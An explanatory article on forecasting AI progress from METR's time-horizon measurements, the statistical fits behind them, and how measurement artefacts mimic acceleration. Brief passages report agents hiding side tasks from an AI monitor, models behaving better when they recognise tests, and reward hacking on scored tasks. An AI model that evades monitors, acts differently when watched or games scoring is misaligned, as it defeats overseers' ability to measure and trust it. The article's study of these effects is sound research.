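# Extrapolating trends in AI capability and safety metrics, and telling real instability from measurement artefacts

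## What is extrapolated and what can go wrong

Trend extrapolation in artificial intelligence (AI) means measuring successive AI systems on one scale, fitting a curve to the measurements and extending it to later dates. Analysts do this to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability or danger. The method requires no theory of how AI works, only data and the assumption that the trend will continue. Similar extrapolations have worked reasonably well in neighbouring fields. The most famous is Moore's law, on the growing number of components on a computer chip. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists that record among the method's strengths and the inability to foresee a breakthrough or a plateau among its limits.

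The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, and an AI's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that it will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. An AI with a two-hour horizon typically finishes such a task several times faster than a person would. Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, at around 50 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

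### Who extrapolates, and what depends on it

METR and the research group Epoch AI do much of the systematic tracking. Kwa and colleagues noted that many leading AI developers have committed to choosing safety precautions according to measured capabilities. Forecasts help these developers estimate how long they have to prepare those precautions.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has gone further and tied a threshold to the slope of a trend. The threshold is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. The slope matters because the rate of progress "determines how quickly the risks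 from advanced models increase", as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish put it in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Governments are another audience for these trends. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to fix triggers in advance for revising their plans, such as the day AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. When that might happen depends heavily on which trend one extends. They write that agents would manage weeklong subprojects by the late 2020s if the long-run growth in time horizons held, and perhaps as early as late 2026 if the more recent, faster growth persisted. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cited the growth of time horizons during 2025 as a reason the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back,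 needed an early update. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that AI companies should have to track and publish indicators of AI speeding up its own development. Investors also study METR's chart, according to The Indian Express.

These examples all concern capability metrics, which measure what a system can do. Safety metrics measure harm or safeguards, such as how often a system misbehaves or how much effort it takes to break a protection. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had a second task to pursue alongside their ordinary one, while another AI model reviewed their actions and flagged the agents that were doing something extra. The share of cases the monitor judges correctly is a safety metric. It varied with the relative strength of the agent and the monitor, so it can change when a company upgrades either of them.

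AI systems typically recognise when someone is testing them, and METR reports that they behave better when they do. A fall in a safety metric such as the misbehaviour rate may therefore come from better conduct or from better recognition of tests, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

### The terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that analysts use to compare AI systems. Once the best systems solve most of the hardest tasks, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer show the upper limit of their ability. Developers then write a harder one, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so no single benchmark yields a long trend line, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR addressed this by putting tasks from several collections on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them.

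Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 to 16. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on such a chart, and the length of that interval is its doubling time. If the points bend upwards from the line, the doubling time is shrinking, which people call acceleration.

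Every point has a confidence interval, a range of values around the estimate that are compatible with the data. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. METR computes its intervals by repeatedly redrawing its tasks and the attempts at them at random and measuring how much the estimate changes. The intervals can be very wide. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, for which METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 3.7 doublings above the lower one, or 26 months apart on the trend line at seven months per doubling.

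The width comes from truncated data, meaning measurements that the test cuts off at some limit. If a test has hardly any tasks longer than a day, a system that could handle a week's work and one that could handle a month's will both solve nearly everything and get nearly the same score. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours.

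The fitting window is the span of dates from which the analyst takes data to fit the trend. The analyst must also choose a shape for the curve, and most of the debate is about three shapes. An exponential has a constant doubling time. An S-curve, such as the logistic, grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. A hyperbolic curve grows faster than any exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date.

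### From one hour to one working month

Kwa and colleagues took 167 working hours as one month of human work and asked when AI systems would reach a horizon of that length. If the horizon grows exponentially, the waiting time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the starting value. Going from 1 hour to 167 hours takes log₂(167), or about 7.4, doublings.

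At seven months per doubling, the wait is about 52 months. METR (2026) published revised estimates in January in which the horizon had doubled every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023, and at that pace the wait is about 32 months. Counting from March 2025, when the best systems had a horizon of roughly one hour, the wait would end in summer 2029 at the slower pace and in late 2027 at the faster one.

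The same formula shows which errors matter most. If the starting value is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by a single doubling time. Even a tenfold error moves it by only 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the slower pace. An error in the doubling time is worse over long distances, because it multiplies the whole wait. And the formula holds only for the exponential. Suppose that the first doubling, from 1 hour to 2, takes seven months in every case, and only the shape differs:

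| Curve | Formula for the horizon H at time t | Doubling time | Wait from 1 hour to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | H = H₀ · 2^(t/T) | Constant, T | About 52 months |
| S-curve (logistic) | H = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Lengthens as H nears the ceiling K | More than 52 months; never, if K is below 167 hours |
| Hyperbolic | H = C / (t₀ − t) | Halves with each doubling | Just under 14 months, with infinity at 14 |

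The hyperbolic result follows directly from the halving, although it looks like a mistake at first. The successive periods are 7 months, 3.5, 1.75 and so on, and their total never exceeds 14 months.

### Unstable systems and unstable estimates

People use "instability" to mean two things here. It can mean a change in the AI systems or their safeguards, such as faster growth or a protection that stops working. It can also mean a forecast that swings because the analyst added a data point, moved the time window or picked another curve, even though the systems stayed the same. A change in the systems may call for precautions, while a swing in the forecast calls for better measurement. A company or government that confuses the two will either overreact to noise or dismiss a real warning.

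There is good evidence that AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to each of four capability metrics and scored them on how well they predicted unseen data. Three of the four metrics had sped up relative to a single straight trend from 2023 onward. The best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and to other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The broad result held under four different ways of selecting and preparing the data, as one would expect if the systems themselves had changed. It is less clear how widely the acceleration applies, because the three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. The fourth metric, a coding test with few attempts and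 no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models and could easily have missed one.

A second, more recent case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR researchers examined the company's internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on AECI have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Because the interval stays well above 1, chance is an unlikely explanation. For the speed-up as a whole, METR allows a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez. Anthropic's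 threshold, two years of progress in one, is in the middle of that range. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows the other kind of instability. It was twice the estimate for the previous leader, released two months before, and lay above the trend line, so many people saw a sudden leap. Lee argued that, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, nobody could tell from that point whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. That doubt was reasonable for a single point, but it does not count against Epoch AI's result, which rests on many models and several tests. The two kinds of instability can also occur together. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that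 the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### The test, the window and the curve

False instability has three main sources.

The first is the test. Some faults in a test do little damage to a trend. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the whole line moves up on the logarithmic chart and its slope stays put. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found something close to this when reworking METR's estimates of human working time: plausible systematic errors moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. A false acceleration needs an error that changes with the strength of the model. METR's revision of January 2026 produced a shift of that sort. It enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimates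 for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower on the left and higher on the right, the line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulty. (It had also re-estimated fewer models, so the two sets of points do not match exactly.)

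Changing the time window can shift the estimate as much, even when the test stays the same. On the enlarged set of tasks, METR's doubling time is 196 days for the period since 2019, with older estimates filling in for the earliest models. It is 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At a doubling time of 89 days, the time horizon would grow from one hour to one working month in about 22 months. Real acceleration would produce this pattern, but the shorter windows also contain fewer models, so each model has more influence on the fitted trend.

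The last choice is which curve to fit, and the data may not be enough to settle it. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not try to fit an S-curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Epoch AI, with a year's more data, found that on any one metric several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, and concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate. Curves that fit past data similarly well can still give dates for a one-month horizon that are years apart.

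## How test results become a point on a trend, and why the newest points are the least certain

Each point on METR's chart is a model's time horizon, estimated by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. This works well when the model fails many of the longer tasks. The strongest models of 2026 no longer fail many of them, so their estimated horizons depend far more on a few tasks and on how METR handles the data.

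### Timing people and testing models

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 task set, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks each. Sixty-six are tiny software chores from a collection called SWAA, and the shortest take a person about a second. Another 157 come from HCAST, a broader collection of software tasks, and 5 come from RE-Bench, whose long problems involve improving machine-learning code. No task is longer than 30 hours. All are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so a program can score them.

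To measure how long a task takes, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives a single slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If a task has no successful attempts, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. Because the professionals start with no knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their everyday job.

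The AI model works through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and keeps it going from one step to the next. METR tries out scaffolds on a small practice set, then runs the model several times on every task in the main set. It described six attempts per task on its website in August and typically eight in a March analysis. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where a model passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct any affected results. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

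The software that runs the tests could change the results. In January, METR replaced its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the older tasks, the estimated horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes with Inspect, and the estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. Despite these shifts, METR found statistically significant differences in task scores for only two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, which both did better with Vivaria. On the enlarged task set, three models got nearly the same horizons with either system. METR attributes most of the January revision to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

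### The success curve and the two horizons

METR fits a separate curve to each model's results. It assumes that the probability of success falls with the length of the task in the following way:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, and METR estimates h and β for the model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal (h/t)^β.

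A program uses maximum likelihood to find the h and β that make the observed passes and fails as probable as possible. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. This stops the largest families from dominating the fit.

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any probability of success p:

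p-horizon = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The second figure is roughly a tenth of the first, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

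A slope of 0.6 is shallow, which gives strange results at both ends of the curve. The same formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. For long tasks, the predicted success rate is still 37% at 30 hours and doesn't fall to 20% until about 123 hours. The longest tasks in the set are far shorter than that, so there is no data for most of the lower half of the curve.

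The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating one task eight times therefore yields much less information than trying eight different tasks, and the number of tasks limits the precision of the whole measurement.

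METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, a random redrawing of the data that takes this into account. The bootstrap first draws task families with repeats allowed, so some come up twice and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, recalculates the weights and refits the curve. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

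The interval describes how much the horizon would vary with a new set of tasks of the same kind. Two models tested on the same tasks share part of that variation, so one may be clearly better even if their intervals overlap. The bootstrap treats every human time as exact and the shape of the curve as correct, so errors in either can shift the estimate without widening the interval.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

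METR's method needs data on how long tasks take humans, which most benchmarks don't have. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't need this data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) introduced a statistical framework that combines many benchmarks into one scale with a wider range than any single benchmark. A single benchmark can't distinguish between models that are too weak for it, which all score 0%, or between models that are too strong for it.

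The framework is a form of item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

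If a model has taken two benchmarks, an analyst can use its scores to put both on the same scale. Suppose that both slopes are 1 and that a model scores 95% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one. In log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), these scores are 2.9 and −1.4, so the hard benchmark is 4.3 units more difficult. A newer model that scores 60% on the hard benchmark has a capability 0.4 units above that benchmark's difficulty, and so 4.7 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty. The analyst can then compare it with an old model that took only the easy benchmark. With real data, a program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from many overlapping scores.

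The resulting score has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so Epoch AI has to fix the scale by convention. A ten-point gain does not translate directly into hours of work.

Joining benchmarks delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. On a single benchmark, going from 98% to 99% represents the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 67%, but on a 100-question test the first gain is one question and the second is 17. One wrong answer in the key can therefore distort the estimate for a model near the top, and the index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks so that the newest models score near the middle of the range on at least one.

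METR's formula has nearly the same structure, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. But METR sets the difficulties by timing people, while the ECI infers them from the scores of AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) combines the two approaches for METR's 228 tasks by letting difficulty vary flexibly with human time.

### Where the tasks run out

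As Lee explained, the tasks that a model fails set the upper bound on its ability. The estimates below show what happens when few such tasks remain. The first four come from METR's January revision, the interval for Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the figures for Claude Mythos Preview from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate divided by lower end | Upper end divided by estimate |
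|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 1.9 | 3.4 |

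The lower end of the interval stays at about half the estimate for every model, from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview. Only the upper end moves far from the estimate. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks and had few failures. In some rounds of the bootstrap, those failures are hardly sampled, so the fitted curve stays high through the longest task and crosses 50% far beyond it. In this range, METR can be fairly confident that a model has reached a certain level, but much less confident that it hasn't gone well past it.

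The smaller ratio for Mythos Preview doesn't mean that METR measured it more precisely than Opus 4.6, because the upper ends of both intervals, 55 and 66 hours, lie well beyond the longest task and depend on the logistic curve keeping the same shape beyond the tested range. METR described the Mythos Preview result as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long. When METR added the model to its public list on 8 May 2026, it also added its warning about values above 16 hours. In August, Mythos Preview was still the last model on the list, which had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR generally attributes such gaps to its limited capacity.

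METR had anticipated this problem, and its January revision more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours, from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than before, and had estimated the lengths of the rest. The bootstrap treats those estimates as exact, so the narrower interval makes the measurement look more certain than it is. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also described the enlarged set as already nearly saturated.

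There are few long tasks, and their length may not be a good guide to their difficulty. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had done better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. METR's curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so it cannot reproduce this pattern. With so few tasks, the pattern could be chance. It could also come from wrong time estimates, or from long tasks that happen to suit these models. All three would matter most for the newest points on the chart.

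### How much the method itself matters

In March 2026 METR published *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, in which Alexander Barry recalculated the horizons under other reasonable assumptions. Barry focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was therefore the most sensitive to the choice of assumptions. The table gives the model's 50% horizon under several of them. The values for the common slope and the cap are calculated from percentages in the study.

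| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Success on every task under 15 minutes | about 9 hours |
| One slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Standard method, adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

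A mistake that METR had corrected on 3 March prompted the study. METR's program scored each pair of h and β by how probable it was, but also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β. This common technique, called regularisation, made all the curves a little too shallow. For a strong model, most of the data are successes on the left of the curve. A shallower curve through those successes crosses 50% later, so the horizon comes out too long. For a weak model, most of the data are failures on the right, and the horizon comes out too short.

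The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. According to Natural 20's *The scariest chart in AI*, METR had originally estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval that reached 98 hours. A 20% error is small compared with that interval, but the error lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, which made the trend line slightly too steep.

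**Failures on very easy tasks.** AI models occasionally fail at trivial tasks, but the logistic curve predicts nearly certain success on very short ones. Maximum likelihood penalises confident errors heavily, so a failure where the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as much as one where it gave 50%. These failures make the fitted slope shallower, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks and the 80% point toward shorter ones.

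Barry tested this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, and together these changes imply that β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. So a quarter of the original 50% horizon came from the model's mistakes on easy tasks, which carry no information about whether it can do a day's work. The same change had little effect on the 50% horizons of other models, because they had failed enough long tasks to constrain their curves.

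Barry also replaced the logistic curve with about ten alternatives. Some kept its shape but capped the chance of success at 99.5%, or gave all models the same slope. Others used curves with thicker tails, which allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, or reduced the influence of confident errors. A few used no formula and averaged or smoothed the success rates of tasks of similar length. Across the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. For recent models, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

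To see which curve was best, Barry hid one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and scored its predictions for the hidden family. The version with a single slope for all models did best on both scoring rules, though several others, including METR's own, came close. This is probably because the data are too thin to estimate a separate slope for every model, so separate slopes mostly add noise. If all models share a slope, the formula for the 80% horizon implies that the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is the same for every model, so both must grow at the same rate. An analyst who found the 80% horizon growing faster than the 50% horizon would therefore have to show that the slopes had really changed, which is hard to do with this set of tasks.

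About 15% of the tasks are public, including all 5 from RE-Bench. These could inflate a model's score if its developer had trained it on them. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, in either direction, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%.

The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 had never solved one RE-Bench problem and had solved two others in only a quarter of its attempts. Opus 4.6 solved the first problem and one of the other two in every attempt, and the third in 86% of attempts. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so the improvement looks genuine. But a handful of tasks, all of one kind, accounted for almost five hours of its twelve-hour time horizon.

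The human completion times contain errors. Barry assessed these errors by comparing the times of different people who completed the same task, and by comparing estimated times with those METR later measured. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's presumed true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. A task that METR lists with an estimated time of 16 hours might easily take 4 hours or 64 hours.

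Such errors don't cancel out at the edge of the range. The tasks with the longest listed times include some whose times happen to be too high, just as the top scorers in an exam include many who were lucky that day. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than listed, which would mean that models that solve them get too much credit. Barry tried two ways of estimating the effect.

The simpler one was to cap all task lengths at 8 hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%, though some were still above 8 hours. Barry took this as a sign that the long horizons didn't come from a few tasks whose lengths were wildly overestimated. That seems right, although a horizon longer than every task in the capped data is an extrapolation.

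The other method, SIMEX, adds noise in order to work out what would happen without it. Its steps were:

1. Estimate how much noise the listed times already contain.
2. Add a known amount of further random noise to them and fit the success curve again, 200 times for each amount.
3. Plot the average horizon against the amount of noise.
4. Extend that relationship backwards past the real data, to the point where the noise would be zero.

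For Opus 4.6, the horizon rose as the noise increased, and extending the line backwards reduced the estimate by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The adjustment barely changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. It also brought the rival curves closer together. On the full set of tasks, four versions that had ranged from about 8 to 12 hours then ranged from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. Some of the disagreement between curves may therefore have come from how each handles noisy times.

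The method extrapolates into a region with no data, so its result is rough. When Barry added about as much noise as the times already had, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. Barry could not rule out a true correction anywhere from zero to 60%.

There is also an error in the opposite direction, because METR counts only successful human attempts, and the people who gave up or failed would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raised the AI horizons by 28% to 47%, about as much as the noise adjustment lowers them for Opus 4.6. Including the uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If METR assigned its best people to its hardest tasks, the listed times for those tasks would be too short compared with the others, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR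 for the data to test this.

Barry concluded that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these modelling decisions. With another set of tasks of the same kind, the horizon could often be half or double the estimate, while most of the alternative calculations stayed within the confidence interval. For Opus 4.6, that interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even using only private tasks and adjusting for noise gives 5 hours 20 minutes, which is at the bottom of the interval. Some versions of that combined calculation fall just below the interval, but none changes the estimate by close to the interval's full width.

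The modelling decisions still matter for the trend, because most of them affect the newest models more than the older ones. Lowering the last point by 36% removes 0.64 of a doubling, or about 12 weeks of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023. If the earlier points don't change, the fitted line becomes flatter. An apparent acceleration that shows only in the last one or two models can therefore appear or vanish depending on the choice of curve. An acceleration that began several models earlier is much harder to explain this way.

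### Longer tasks and tasks without a clock

METR designed its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 differently, to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (METR, 2026) describes five tests chosen for difficult, long work and ten business days of access to the model. One test was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another used a set of rated conceptual arguments. A few demanding tests can help answer METR's question, but their results can't be plotted on the old chart.

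On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update, which extended the chart. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks far longer than those in the earlier set, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 was as long as a 40-hour working week, so METR could not have established this with the old set.

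The longer tasks restore some of the missing upper bound, but they also bring back the problem of measuring human times, at greater expense. If three people each spend a week on one task, that takes 120 hours of paid professional work, and some of them may fail. The lengths of the new tasks are again at least partly estimates. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's working week directly with Mythos Preview's 16 hours is also risky, because some of the difference of about 1.3 doublings may come from the change of tasks, as happened with the January revision.

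Trends are harder to establish on the open-ended tasks, because success on them is a matter of judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Even so, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Grades like these show improvement, but they have no unit like the hour, and there is no obvious way to calculate a doubling time from them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

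## Exponential growth or the first half of an S-curve

Exponential growth cannot continue forever. A forecaster who extends METR's exponential trend assumes that the ceiling is well above the range of the forecast. The data points on the chart are poor evidence for or against that assumption, because an S-curve far below its ceiling looks almost the same as an exponential.

### Why early data leave the ceiling open

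The usual S-curve is the logistic:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and m is the midpoint, the date when y reaches half of L. Differentiating y and dividing by y gives the relative growth rate, which is growth as a fraction of the current level:

(dy/dt) / y = k(1 − y/L)

An exponential grows at a constant relative rate k. A logistic S-curve grows at a relative rate of k(1 − y/L), where y is its current height and L is its ceiling, so at a tenth of the ceiling its rate is only a tenth below k. A doubling time that started at 7 months is then 7 / 0.9, or about 7.8 months. The S-curve is also a tenth below the exponential it followed at the start, because the ratio of the two curves is also 1 − y/L.

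| Height as a share of the ceiling | Doubling time at that moment | Shortfall from the early exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 months | 1% |
| 10% | 7.8 months | 10% |
| 25% | 9.3 months | 25% |
| 50% | 14 months | 50% |
| 80% | 35 months | 80% |

METR (2026) put the usual error of a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, which is as large as the amount by which an S-curve falls short of an exponential at its midpoint. Fitting a line through many models averages out some of the noise, but not enough to tell the early part of an S-curve from an exponential. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161 days. On an S-curve that started with a doubling time of 131 days, the doubling time at a tenth of the ceiling would be 146 days, well inside that interval.

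There is a more basic problem. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the logistic's denominator is negligible, and the formula reduces to

y ≈ L · e^(−km) · e^(kt)

Early data can determine the growth rate k and the product L · e^(−km), but not the ceiling L and the midpoint m separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint seven months later barely changes the early curve. If two S-curves start out together, one with a ceiling of 10 hours and the other with a ceiling of 1,000, the second is at about 67 minutes when the first reaches 60. An analyst would have to distinguish 60 minutes from 67 to choose between them, but METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an estimate of 60 minutes, runs from 32 to 106.

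This is why METR does not fit a logistic, which it warns could give "wildly different asymptotes". For the same reason, METR's 2025 comparison of curve shapes is not evidence against an S-curve with a distant ceiling. An exponential fit the data better than a straight line or a hyperbola, with an R² of 0.98, meaning that the release date accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But such an S-curve would have had nearly the same R².

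### A plateau fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

The inflection point is where a curve on a non-logarithmic chart stops getting steeper and begins to flatten. On a logistic curve it is halfway to the ceiling, so the claim implies a low ceiling. METR's estimates for the models on either side of that June date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4. The fitted curve must have been near 100 minutes then, which puts its ceiling at roughly 200 minutes (3 hours 20 minutes).

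That result depends on the scale of the fit. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the older models, with horizons of seconds or a few minutes, have almost no influence. A logistic that passes 100 minutes in June 2025 and also runs close to the other models of that year has to be very steep, with an early doubling time of around 70 days. It gives the first GPT-4, in March 2023, a horizon of a few seconds, whereas METR estimated 5.4 minutes. That is too low by a factor of fifty or more, which is a large error on a logarithmic scale, but the difference is only about five minutes, which hardly affects a fit done in minutes.

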